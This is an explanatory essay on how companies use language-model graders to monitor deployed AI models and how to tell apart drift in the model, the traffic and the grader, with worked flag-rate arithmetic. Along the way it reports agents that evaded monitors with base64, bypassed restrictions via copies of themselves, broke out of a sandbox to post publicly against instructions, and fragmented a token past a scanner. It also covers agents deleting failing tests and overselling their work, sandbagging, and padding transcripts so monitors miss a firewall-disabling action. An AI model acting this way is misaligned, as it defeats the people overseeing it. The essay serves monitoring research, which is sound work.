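# Telling Monitor Drift Apart from Model Drift in Deployed Behavioral Monitoring

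## How deployed models are monitored by other models

Companies that deploy large language models, as chat assistants or as agents that write code and run commands, use other language models to monitor them because no staff could read millions of conversations. The monitoring model, called the grader, reads the record of the deployed model's work and flags whatever matches a description of unwanted behavior, such as lying about a test result. The flag rate is the share of outputs that the grader flags in a given period. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the aim of monitoring as catching mistakes and unauthorised actions so that automated safeguards or human reviewers can step in. It also says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

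A flag rate can rise over time because the monitored model is misbehaving more, because users have started asking for different things, or because the grader is making different mistakes. The flag rate alone is not enough to tell these causes apart.

### From a transcript to an alarm

The grader reads transcripts, which contain the user's messages, the model's replies, any tool calls with their results, and sometimes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. A company gives the grader either every transcript or a sample. The grader also receives a prompt built around a rubric, which describes the behavior to look for. Rubrics can run to several pages. The ones Zhang (2026) used at the research lab Transluce for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* contain a definition, a decision procedure, worked examples and a format for the answer. They also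 cover cases that a reader might not anticipate. For example, an agent that skips a required review and runs it later still counts as having evaded it.

The grader then returns a score. Transluce's graders gave one yes or no on whether the behavior occurred and another on whether it was severe. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes graders at OpenAI that rated each issue's severity from 0 to 7. Someone has to choose the threshold at which such a rating becomes a flag, and moving it from 4 to 5 can lower the flag rate overnight even though the monitored model hasn't changed. Some graders return no score. When Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, asked a range of models to label agent transcripts, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused. Transluce used Opus 5 as its grader, but with a different prompt. A pipeline therefore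 also needs a rule for missing scores.

A single serious flag can go straight to a human reviewer, who reads the transcript to see what happened. A company can also set an alarm for when the overall flag rate leaves its usual range. This alarm is harder to act on than a single flag, because no one transcript can show why the rate changed.

### Two monitoring programs

By March 2026, OpenAI was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to grade 99.9% of the traffic from its staff's coding agents. The grader received everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought. The more severe cases went to a human within 30 minutes. The grader found agents that encoded commands in base64 to get around monitors, called other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming.

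That last result is less reliable the more the grader misses, and there was little evidence of how much it missed. The grader had flagged everything that employees reported on their own, plus more. But employees report only what they notice, and a busy engineer would probably also miss a behavior too subtle for a grader that reads the agent's full reasoning.

The system has since grown. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. If each layer passes on only what it flags, the flag rate depends on the layer where it is measured, and a probe that starts missing cases will lower the counts in every later layer.

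Transluce's program measured behavior but did not monitor it continuously. Zhang's team graded 8,600 real coding sessions for two behaviors. "Overselling" is when the agent gives the user a more favorable impression of its work than the evidence supports. "Monitor evasion" is when it weakens a check on its own work without permission, for example by deleting a failing test. Some sessions came from the lab's own traffic and the rest from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had opted in to public logging. The same graders were used for both sources. They flagged severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of 4,990 public sessions and 0.0% of 3,671 lab sessions, and severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 lab sessions.

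The same graders, using the same rubrics, found a rate of nearly 2% in one body of traffic and nearly zero in another. Zhang gives reasons to suspect that the traffic caused the difference. Many sessions contain no review process to evade, and a single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects spelled out detailed review rules. If that user had switched to another tool, the public rate would have dropped toward 1% with no change in any model. *SWE-chat* describes its volunteers as early adopters who may not resemble other users of coding agents.

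### Error rates and the sets that measure them

The true rate is the share of transcripts that careful human reviewers would judge to show the behavior if they could read them all. A company wants to know this rate but sees only the flag rate, which is the share of transcripts the monitor flags.

Sensitivity, usually called recall in machine-learning papers, is the probability that the grader flags an output that shows the behavior. Specificity is the probability that the grader passes an output that does not show it, and one minus specificity is the false-alarm rate. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It is 0 for a grader that flags outputs with and without the behavior at the same rate, and 1 for a perfect grader.

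Both probabilities can vary for the same grader. Hall and Thompson found that, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the strongest models caught nearly all cases of reward hacking (cheating on the way a task is scored) but only around 80% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), which makes J about 0.75 for sandbagging. Error rates can also differ between strata, which are slices of the traffic such as a single topic, length band or writing style.

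To estimate error rates, a company needs a calibration set, which is a set of outputs that humans have labelled. Such sets are scarce. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, released a labelled dataset of 10,919 agent transcripts because the lack of public ones left few ways to measure monitors' accuracy. Hall and Thompson ran their tests on that dataset.

Calibrating a grader for a rare behavior takes many transcripts. If the true rate is 1%, a random thousand transcripts will contain about ten that show the behavior, far too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. The usual remedy is to add extra bad cases to the set, as Sheahan did. This is sensible, but it distorts precision, the share of flags that are correct, because precision depends on how common the behavior is. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 has a precision of 99% on a set where half the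 outputs are bad, but only 48% on live traffic with a true rate of 1%.

An anchor set is a frozen set of outputs that the grader scores repeatedly. Because the outputs never change, if the scores move by more than the grader's ordinary randomness, the grader has changed. This method doesn't require human labels, but it doesn't show how the grader handles new material unlike the frozen set.

### The flag-rate equation

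Flags come from two places. Some outputs show the behavior, and the grader catches a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The others do not show it, and the grader wrongly flags a share equal to its false-alarm rate. Adding the two gives:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the true rate of a behavior is 1%, then 1,000 out of 100,000 transcripts show it. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 900 of those, along with 990 of the 99,000 clean transcripts. That makes 1,890 flags, a flag rate of 1.89%, and more than half of the flags are wrong even though the grader is quite good.

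The table follows the same 100,000 transcripts through three changes.

| What changes | Correct flags | False alarms | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 990 | 1.89% | 48% |
| The behavior doubles, to 2% | 1,800 | 980 | 2.78% | 65% |
| The false-alarm rate doubles, to 2% | 900 | 1,980 | 2.88% | 31% |
| The behavior doubles and sensitivity halves, to 0.45 | 900 | 980 | 1.88% | 48% |

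The main difficulty is telling the second and third rows apart. In one, the monitored model shows the behavior twice as often, and in the other its behavior is unchanged, yet the flag rates differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. With a sample of 10,000 transcripts, chance alone moves a rate of this size by about 0.16 points (one standard error). Distinguishing 2.78% from 2.88% with reasonable confidence would take about 110,000 transcripts. Even then, the cause of the difference would be unclear, because a false-alarm rate of 1.9% instead of 2% is enough to turn 2.88% into 2.78%. More data makes the estimate of the flag rate more precise but doesn't help identify which of the three quantities on the right-hand side has changed.

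Rearranging the equation shows why rarity matters so much:

flag rate = false-alarm rate + true rate × J

In this example, a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate increases the flag rate by 0.99 points, and a rise of one point in the true rate increases it by 0.89. The extra point doubles the rate of a behavior that occurs 1% of the time, but it only lowers the grader's specificity from 99% to 98%, which nobody would notice in ordinary use. Even a calibration set with 500 clean transcripts would show about ten false alarms instead of five, a difference that chance produces fairly often. The two kinds of drift are much easier to tell apart when the behavior is common. At a true rate of 30%, doubling the behavior raises the flag rate from 27.7% to 54.4%, while doubling the false-alarm rate raises it only to 28.4%.

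Many behaviors that companies track are far rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. The paper uses 10 in 100,000 as an example rate and puts the lowest rate the method can measure at about 1 in 200,000 messages. With the grader from the table, a behavior that occurs 10 times in 100,000 yields about 1,009 flags, of which nine are correct. If the behavior becomes twice as common, the total rises to about 1,018. A grader for behaviors this rare needs a specificity far above 99%, and at that level even a very small drop in specificity matters.

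Hall and Thompson conclude that AI graders are not yet fit for catching nearly every case of a behavior but are extremely useful for estimating how common it is on average. The second conclusion is too generous, because the raw flag rate includes false alarms. At their operating point for sandbagging, a true rate of 1% would produce a flag rate of 5.75%, almost six times too high. Subtracting the false alarms makes the estimate useful, but that requires a false-alarm rate that still holds on current traffic.

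Human review of flagged transcripts can distinguish some of these cases. Precision is 65% when the behavior doubles and 31% when the false alarms double, so a reviewer who reads a hundred random flags could tell those two rows of the table apart. The same reviewer would not notice the change in the last row, where the behavior has doubled but the grader misses half of what it used to catch, so the flag rate and precision look the same as before. To find what the grader missed, people have to read transcripts that it passed, and when the behavior is rare, they must read a great many to find a single miss.

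### What a wrong diagnosis costs

If a company blames the model when the grader is at fault, it may roll back a good release. Users then lose whatever the new model did better and get the old model's faults again. For example, Sheahan's graders found fewer untrue statements from GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. Engineers also search the training process for a cause that isn't there. The flag rate may not recover after the rollback, because the faulty grader still grades the old model's outputs.

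The opposite mistake is to blame a noisy grader for a real regression. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) illustrates the possible consequences. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for long periods spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted its results to a public GitHub repository against instructions. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, so the model split the token into fragments and reassembled it at runtime. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the incidents, added a monitor that follows whole sessions, and then restored limited access. It closed the GitHub posting quickly, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

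These incidents were easy to diagnose because the transcripts clearly showed the misbehavior; in the token case, the model wrote that it was getting around the scanner. A slow rise in something milder, like overselling, leaves no such evidence. Operators may then take the extra alerts for false alarms and raise the threshold, which lowers the monitor's sensitivity just when the behavior may be spreading. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new monitor conservative and has kept tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. This tuning is reasonable, but it means that if interruptions become rarer, the count alone will not show whether the model has improved or the monitor has become more lenient.

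## What it means for the model, the traffic or the grader to drift

The flag-rate equation treats all of a company's traffic as one pool at one moment. Real traffic mixes coding sessions, medical questions, homework and much else, and both the behavior and the grader's mistakes are more common in some parts of the mix than in others. A version of the equation that can describe drift has a separate term for each stratum s in each period t:

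flag rate(t) = sum over s of share(s,t) × [true rate(s,t) × sensitivity(s,t) + (1 − true rate(s,t)) × (1 − specificity(s,t))]

The share is the fraction of the period's traffic in the stratum. The expression in brackets is the earlier equation applied to that stratum alone.

Suppose a company's traffic has two strata. Chat questions make up 80% of the traffic and have a true rate of 0.5%. Coding sessions are the other 20% and have a true rate of 3%. The grader catches 90% of the bad outputs in both, and it wrongly flags 1% of clean chats and 2% of clean coding sessions. The overall flag rate is then 2.08%. The table shows five things that could happen next.

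| Change | Example | Flag rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.08% | 1.0% |
| Traffic drift | Coding grows from 20% to 40% of traffic | 2.72% | 1.5% |
| Model drift | The true rate in coding rises from 3% to 6.6% | 2.72% | 1.7% |
| New grader version | The false-alarm rate rises by 0.64 points in both strata | 2.72% | 1.0% |
| Error shift | The false-alarm rate in coding rises from 2% to 5.3% | 2.72% | 1.0% |
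| New human standard | Reviewers count more outputs as bad | 2.08% | above 1.0% |

### Exact definitions

Traffic drift is a change in the share of traffic that falls in each stratum. In the table, the model behaves as before on each kind of input but misbehaves 50% more often overall, because users have moved toward work where it misbehaves more. An alarm caused by traffic drift can therefore indicate a real problem even though the model hasn't changed. This definition only works if the strata depend on what users send. If the company sorts traffic by answer length, a model update that makes answers longer will change the shares and look like traffic drift. Even then, long conversations make traffic drift harder to distinguish from model drift, because a user's fifth message is partly a reaction to the model's first four replies.

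Model drift is a change in the true rate on the same kind of input. If the coding stratum fills up with harder projects, its true rate can rise with no change in the model. Finer strata reduce this problem but don't remove it. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, draw a similar distinction for prediction models that do worse in a new setting, such as an employment model that is 70% accurate in West Virginia and 61% accurate in Maryland. They compare the two settings only on inputs that are common in both, and use separate terms for the effect of inputs that are frequent in one and rare in the other. Traffic from a product launched last week is also hard to compare, because its stratum has no earlier true rate.

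When two terms change together, how we divide the resulting change in the flag rate between them is partly a matter of convention. If coding's share of traffic doubles and its true rate also rises to 6.6%, the flag rate reaches 3.99%, a rise of 1.91 points. Each change alone would have added about 0.64 points. The other 0.63 points arise only because both changes happened, and we can't tell from the data how much of them to attribute to the traffic or to the model. Cai and colleagues concede that some of the allocation in their method is also arbitrary.

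A new grader version and an error shift both change sensitivity or specificity. A formula from Wu and Resnick (2024), in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, a study of how to estimate the frequency of something with an imperfect classifier, separates the two. Applied to a grader, it reads:

sensitivity = sum over kinds of output z of P(grader flags z) × P(output is z, given that it shows the behavior)

The same sum over clean outputs gives the false-alarm rate. A grader version change alters the first factor, because the new grader is more or less likely than the old one to flag the same output. An error shift alters the second factor. The grader would still treat each output as before, but the kinds of bad or clean outputs have changed. For example, an agent that used to delete failing tests might start rewriting them so that they always pass. If the grader was never good at spotting rewritten tests,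 its sensitivity falls even though the grader itself hasn't changed.

Version changes can happen without notice. Wu and Resnick were tracking comments on news stories with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, when they found that from May 2022 it returned much lower scores for many comments. Their uncorrected toxicity estimates for Reddit, Twitter and YouTube all dropped at the same time.

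In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) treat a grader version as a function that combines several assessments of an output into one score. An update can shift the whole scale, change the order in which outputs rank, or flatten the scale so that different outputs get the same score. When they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2, 93% of the research proposals in their pool received the same score. If the threshold stays fixed, a shift of the scale raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other. If the scale flattens, the monitor flags nearly everything or nearly nothing, and Youden's J falls toward zero.

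The fifth change is in the human standard. If reviewers decide that leaving out a known bug is now overselling, more outputs count as showing the behavior, even though the outputs and the flags are the same. This changes the true rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, but not the flag rate.

### Why one series cannot identify the cause

A company can record each stratum's share of traffic and its flag rate. Each stratum also has three unknowns: its true rate and the grader's sensitivity and specificity on it. With ten strata, the company has ten flag rates per period from which to estimate thirty unknowns. Splitting the traffic more finely adds three unknowns for each new flag rate.

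Taken alone, a flag rate of 2.78% in one stratum is compatible with any true rate. The true rate could be zero, with every flag a false alarm, or 100%, with a grader that catches only 2.78% of cases. If the company is confident from other evidence that the false-alarm rate lies between 1% and 2% and the sensitivity between 0.8 and 0.95, the true rate must lie between 0.84% and 2.25%. That range is still too wide to show whether a behavior that used to occur 1% of the time has become more common.

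Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers had the same problem with infection rates. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020) gives only a range for the infection rate, because it was uncertain how accurate the tests were and how many untested people were infected. The reliability of a negative result could also have changed over time as testing methods changed, different people came for tests or, over longer periods, the virus mutated. These three changes correspond fairly closely to drift in the grader, the traffic and the model, respectively.

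The transcripts hold far more information than a count of flags, but they do not help without further assumptions. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that even someone who knew everything about the old, labelled data and had unlimited new, unlabelled data could not work out a classifier's accuracy on the new data without assuming something about how the data had changed. Any method that gives the right answer under one such assumption will give a wrong answer under another.

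Estimates of how common a behavior is can depend heavily on what is assumed to stay the same. Wu and Resnick simulated a weak classifier on two sets of 20,000 items, one with 20% positives and one with 60%. They calibrated on the first set and estimated the share of positives in the second under two assumptions. The first was that positives and negatives would each receive the same spread of scores as before, which amounts to stable sensitivity and specificity. This gave an estimate of 60.5%. The second was that an item with a given score was as likely to be positive as before, which gave 23.9%. In another simulation, where the second assumption was true, the right answer was 33.4% and the first assumption gave 98%. With a strong classifier, the gap was much smaller, at 60.2% against 52.6% in the first simulation. A better grader therefore gives some protection against a wrong assumption,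 though the simulated behaviors were far more common than most that companies monitor.

The same calculation works on published figures for OpenAI's monitor for deceptive reasoning. According to AEI, a think tank, OpenAI found deceptive reasoning in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from GPT-5-thinking, and the monitor had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Suppose that the 4.8% and 2.1% are raw flag rates, and that the precision and recall apply to o3. Then o3's true rate was about 4.6%, and the monitor's false-alarm rate was just under 1%. If the monitor has the same recall and false-alarm rate on GPT-5-thinking, that model's true rate is 1.4%, which is 70% lower than o3's. If precision and recall stay the same instead, the true rate is 2.0%, which is 56% lower. The newer model is better under both assumptions.

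### What would pin down each term

The shares are the easiest term to observe because a company can count the inputs in each stratum, as long as the rule for sorting them stays fixed.

To measure model drift, the company needs the old and new models' answers to the same inputs. It can get them by replaying past conversations with the new model, as OpenAI did when it ran GPT-5.5 on recent GPT-5.4 Thinking conversations (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). A live A/B test, which assigns users to models at random, also gives both models the same mix of traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports both kinds of comparison for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

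The two different designs agree well, but holding the traffic fixed doesn't correct for the grader's mistakes, which may differ between the two models' answers. The replay can also introduce errors. When OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking redo replies from its own past traffic, the rates differed from those in production, even though the model and the conversations were the same.

A company can detect a grader version change by having the old and new graders score the same outputs. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) starts from the observation that replacing the evaluator can change a score even when the responses stay fixed. If the company can no longer run the old grader, it can compare the new grader's scores on an anchor set with those the old grader gave earlier. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds human labels to such a set. An anchor set cannot reveal an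 error shift because its outputs never change.

Only fresh human labels on current outputs, both passed and flagged, can do that. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a deployed system in which people relabel about 300 explanations each week, including some that the grader passed, some that it sent back for revision and some that it dropped. The sample leans toward new catalog items, where the team expects most drift. This design is sensible for ordinary quality problems, but 300 outputs are far too few to measure the grader's sensitivity to a rare behavior.

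To detect a change in the human standard, reviewers have to relabel old outputs without seeing the old labels. Li notes that without this check, a gap between the grader and the anchor labels is weaker evidence that the grader has drifted.

### When longer answers set off the alarm

Suppose an update raises the share of long answers a model gives from 20% to 60%. The unwanted behavior still occurs in 1% of answers, and the grader still catches 90% of it. But the grader wrongly flags 3% of clean long answers, compared with 1% of clean short ones, so the overall false-alarm rate rises from 1.4% to 2.2%, and the flag rate rises from 2.29% to 3.08%.

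By the definitions above, this is an error shift with no model drift. The model is what changed, but the behavior stayed the same.

Several reasonable checks would mislead an engineer in this situation. The anchor set would show no change, which would suggest that the grader is not at fault. Replaying identical inputs would show that the new model's answers are flagged more often than the old model's, so the new model would seem to be the cause. Rolling back the model would return the flag rate to 2.29% and appear to confirm the diagnosis. The engineer would find the mistake only by having people label a sample of the new answers. A more capable grader might not prevent the problem, since Yang and colleagues found that stronger graders reduce the bias toward verbose answers but do not remove it.

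OpenAI has published similar cases. On a set of difficult conversations about hate, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 and GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.943, where a lower score means more violations. OpenAI traced the lower score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translation. GPT-5.5 also appeared to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor in replayed ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from those conversations was causing false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models, but it had not confirmed this when it published the system card.

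HealthBench grades answers to health questions against a rubric, and longer answers tend to score higher. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the average answer grew from 2,904 to 4,222 characters and the raw score rose from 63.1 to 64.2. OpenAI now subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and with that adjustment the score fell from 57.7 to 50.9. GPT-5.1 therefore looks slightly better than GPT-5 or much worse, depending on whether the score is adjusted for length. The adjusted score is also an imperfect measure, because longer answers can contain more useful information, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the formula deducts the same amount whether or not the extra text is useful.

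### The 2023 dispute over whether GPT-4 had got worse

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had deteriorated since its release in March. OpenAI denied degrading the model on purpose. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) then compared the March and June versions in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* They reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programming answers that ran exactly as returned from 52% to 10%.

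Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, replied that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% without knowing any mathematics. They gave the models 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". In most cases neither version tested whether the number was prime. One answer listed every factor it needed to check, then declared that none of them divided the number without trying any.

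The questions and the scoring were fixed, so the result reflects a change in GPT-4, not traffic drift or monitor drift. But the test used only prime numbers, and on primes alone a change in the model's default guess looks exactly like a loss of ability.

Narayanan and Kapoor called all the versions "equally awful", which was probably too strong. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to their own test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The choice of composites may explain the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded every number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. That left only about 5% of the composites in their range of 1,000 to 20,000, and the March version may have done much better on the ones they excluded.

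The 42-point fall in the programming score was a false alarm of the kind that longer answers can cause. The June version had started to wrap its code in markdown fences, rows of backticks that make a chat window display text as code but stop the program from running if they are left in. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the test counted this attempt to be helpful as a failure and never checked whether the code was correct. After Chen and colleagues stripped out the extra text, the share of problems solved rose from 52% in March to 70% in June, so the model had become better at programming.

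Whether that drop was an error depends on which behavior the test was meant to measure. It was a very inaccurate measure of wrong code, but it correctly detected ignored instructions, because the prompt had asked for code only. Software that ran the March replies directly would have broken in June. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that changes like this make it hard to build reliable products on a model, but they objected to treating them as evidence that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

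## How an unchanged grader's errors vary with topic, length and style

The script that graded GPT-4's programming answers in 2023 never changed, but it failed far more correct programs in June than in March because the June answers were wrapped in markdown. A language model used as a grader can go wrong in the same way when the outputs it grades get longer, move to another subject or take on a new layout, even if its weights and prompt stay fixed. Any single false-alarm rate for the grader is an average over the outputs it was tested on.

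### How a change in length can raise the flag rate

Suppose a grader wrongly flags 0.5% of clean short chats and 3% of clean long transcripts. In both groups, 0.5% of outputs are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them. Long transcripts then grow from 20% to 40% of traffic.

| | Short chats | Long transcripts | All traffic, 20% long | All traffic, 40% long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
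| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Flag rate | 0.95% | 3.44% | 1.45% | 1.94% |
| Precision | 47% | 13% | 31% | 23% |

The flag rate rises by a third, although the model behaves as before and the grader treats each kind of transcript as before. With 10,000 transcripts a week, the rise is about four standard errors, so an alarm would almost certainly go off. An engineer who assumed that the overall false-alarm rate was still 1% would conclude that the rate of the behavior had doubled, from 0.5% to 1.06%.

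If users caused the change by bringing longer jobs, it counts as traffic drift, since nothing changed within either length stratum. A company that doesn't split its traffic by length would see the same event as an error shift, because its overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1.0% to 1.5%.

### Layout and padding

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. An unbiased grader should call each pair a tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a style bias of +0.76, meaning the share of pairs where it chose markdown was 76 percentage points higher than the share where it chose prose. Three other models scored between +0.40 and +0.72, and GPT-4o was close to neutral at +0.10. Because markdown might be easier to read, Soumik also had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four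 biased models chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

The evidence on length is less consistent. When Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their original length, Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) favored the padded version, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favored the original (−0.12). Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including all five of Soumik's, and found almost no effect, with a correlation between length difference and verdict below 0.011 for every model.

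The disagreement probably comes from the experiments' different designs. Norman and colleagues used real pairs of chatbot answers, and in most real pairs one answer is better, which can decide the verdict regardless of length. Soumik's pairs differed only in padding, so little else could affect the verdict. Norman and colleagues recommend giving less prominence to verbosity bias when validating graders with standard pairwise rubrics, but warn that they tested only one such rubric. I would not extend their advice to monitoring, where the grader scores one transcript at a time against a definition. Neither experiment measured a false-alarm rate for that task.

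A grader biased toward a surface feature makes more errors when that feature becomes less correlated with the right answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that models choosing between two answers to a question about an image tend to pick the more informative one, which was the wrong choice in 32% of the original pairs. Their accuracy on the full original set was above 65%. After the researchers removed pairs until the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above chance, a drop that didn't require any individual verdict to change.

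Some cues meant to signal harm can even be stronger in benign conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tests a risk score that rises as a conversation moves away from its first message. In conversations with three user turns, ordinary users changed the subject so freely that they scored higher than people who were gradually working toward a harmful request. A threshold that caught 90% of the harmful conversations would also have flagged 97.7% of the benign ones.

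### Long transcripts

Agent transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens (word fragments), and a dangerous command may take up one line. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger added 800,000 tokens of harmless work to the start of transcripts in which a coding agent disables a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. Actions in the middle of a transcript were the hardest to find. With 500,000 tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it, a monitor without extended thinking caught only 5% of cases. More reasoning usually improved detection.

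Martin and Roger adjusted their prompts to keep false alarms below 2% on clean transcripts but did not measure that rate precisely, so their result mainly concerns sensitivity. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured both misses and false alarms in 15 guardrails, which are models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. They placed short labelled passages inside neutral Wikipedia text and varied the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. The share of unsafe passages the guardrails caught fell by 50 percentage points on average, while the share of safe passages they passed fell by about one.

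Length itself was the smaller part of the problem. When the team filled the same space with copies of the unsafe passage, the detection rate fell by only 18 points. In the six guardrails whose internals they examined, the model's attention to the passage dropped to between a third and a fifth of its earlier level as the amount of harmless text around it grew. Showing these guardrails the passage alone raised detection from 48% to 70%.

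A loss of sensitivity is much harder to see in the flag rate than a rise in false alarms. In the example above, suppose sensitivity on long transcripts halves, from 0.9 to 0.45, once they make up 40% of traffic. The grader then misses more than half of the bad long transcripts, but the flag rate falls only from 1.94% to 1.85%, which is less than one standard error on 10,000 transcripts.

Long inputs can also break the output format. WildGuard-7B gave unreadable answers for 40% of the longest texts in the *LongGuard* tests. Chen and colleagues counted every unreadable answer as an error, so those on safe text became false alarms. A production parser that treats unreadable answers as passes would instead miss harmful texts, which would lower the flag rate rather than raise it.

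Text length affects some graders much more than others. From the shortest to the longest texts, WildGuard's detection rate fell by 86 points and GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B's by 15. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested whether seven monitors could detect that an assistant had leaked another customer's data, giving each monitor two runs of the same session and a rule for comparing the runs. As sessions grew from 2 to 64 turns, two monitors lost up to 39 points of accuracy, while the other five held steady or improved. Scores on short sessions did not predict which monitors would lose accuracy. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), the accuracy of a small judge, Kev-4B, had already fallen from 78% at 4,000 tokens to about 58% at 8,000, while GPT-5.6 stayed near 81% at every length.

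A grader's accuracy depends heavily on where the evidence lies. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares model judges with three human annotators on 200 coding-agent runs. The judges agreed well with the annotators on local checks, such as whether the agent had damaged its environment. They struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that meant tracking every action across a long log. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that on a related task, finding the step where an agent's run went wrong, the accuracy of existing methods fell from 35–50% on short runs to below 15% on long ones, though longer runs also have more steps to choose from, which makes guessing harder.

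Longer transcripts can make a grader more accurate when they add evidence. *ObjexMT* (2025) tests how well models identify the hidden aim of a conversation in which a user tries to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Average accuracy rose from 33% on the shortest quarter of conversations to 81% on the longest. A company therefore has to measure the effect of length for each behavior and can't assume that its grader does worse on long transcripts.

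### Subject and language

A grader's competence varies by subject, so its performance on one kind of material is weak evidence of its performance on another. On the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with people almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.47 compared with 0.49. On JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, Llama scored 0.28 and Opus scored 0.88.

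Some subjects also contain more borderline cases. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measures how much more often guardrails block harmful requests than benign ones, which is Youden's J in percentage points. One text guardrail scored 87 when the benign requests were ordinary and 22 when they were chosen to look harmful. Both comparisons used the same harmful requests, so its false-alarm rate must have been 65 points higher on the benign requests that looked harmful. Another guardrail's rate was only 9 points higher. Chemistry and medication probably have more of these requests than cooking does, so a shift in topic can raise false alarms even if every user is harmless.

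*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports false alarm rates for each category of legal risk. On one set of legal policies, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail wrongly flagged 60% of clean cases in one category and none in three others. The rates differ by large increments, which suggests that each category has only five or ten clean cases, so the individual figures are rough.

Graders may disagree about what counts as bad when an answer gives regulated advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge answers about regulated subjects such as finance, as well as answers about violence and crime. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a model shouldn't give it, while the other judges rated most of it safe. If Haiku were the monitor, a rise in tax questions in April could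 set off the alarm.

The team also translated the answers from English into five languages and checked whether each judge's safety verdicts stayed the same. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for the consistency expected by chance. Five judges scored between 0.09 and 0.58 on advice and between 0.37 and 0.80 on violence. The sixth gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict, which leaves alpha undefined. Alpha tends to be low when nearly all verdicts are the same, as they often were for advice, so the statistic may explain part of the gap between advice and violence.

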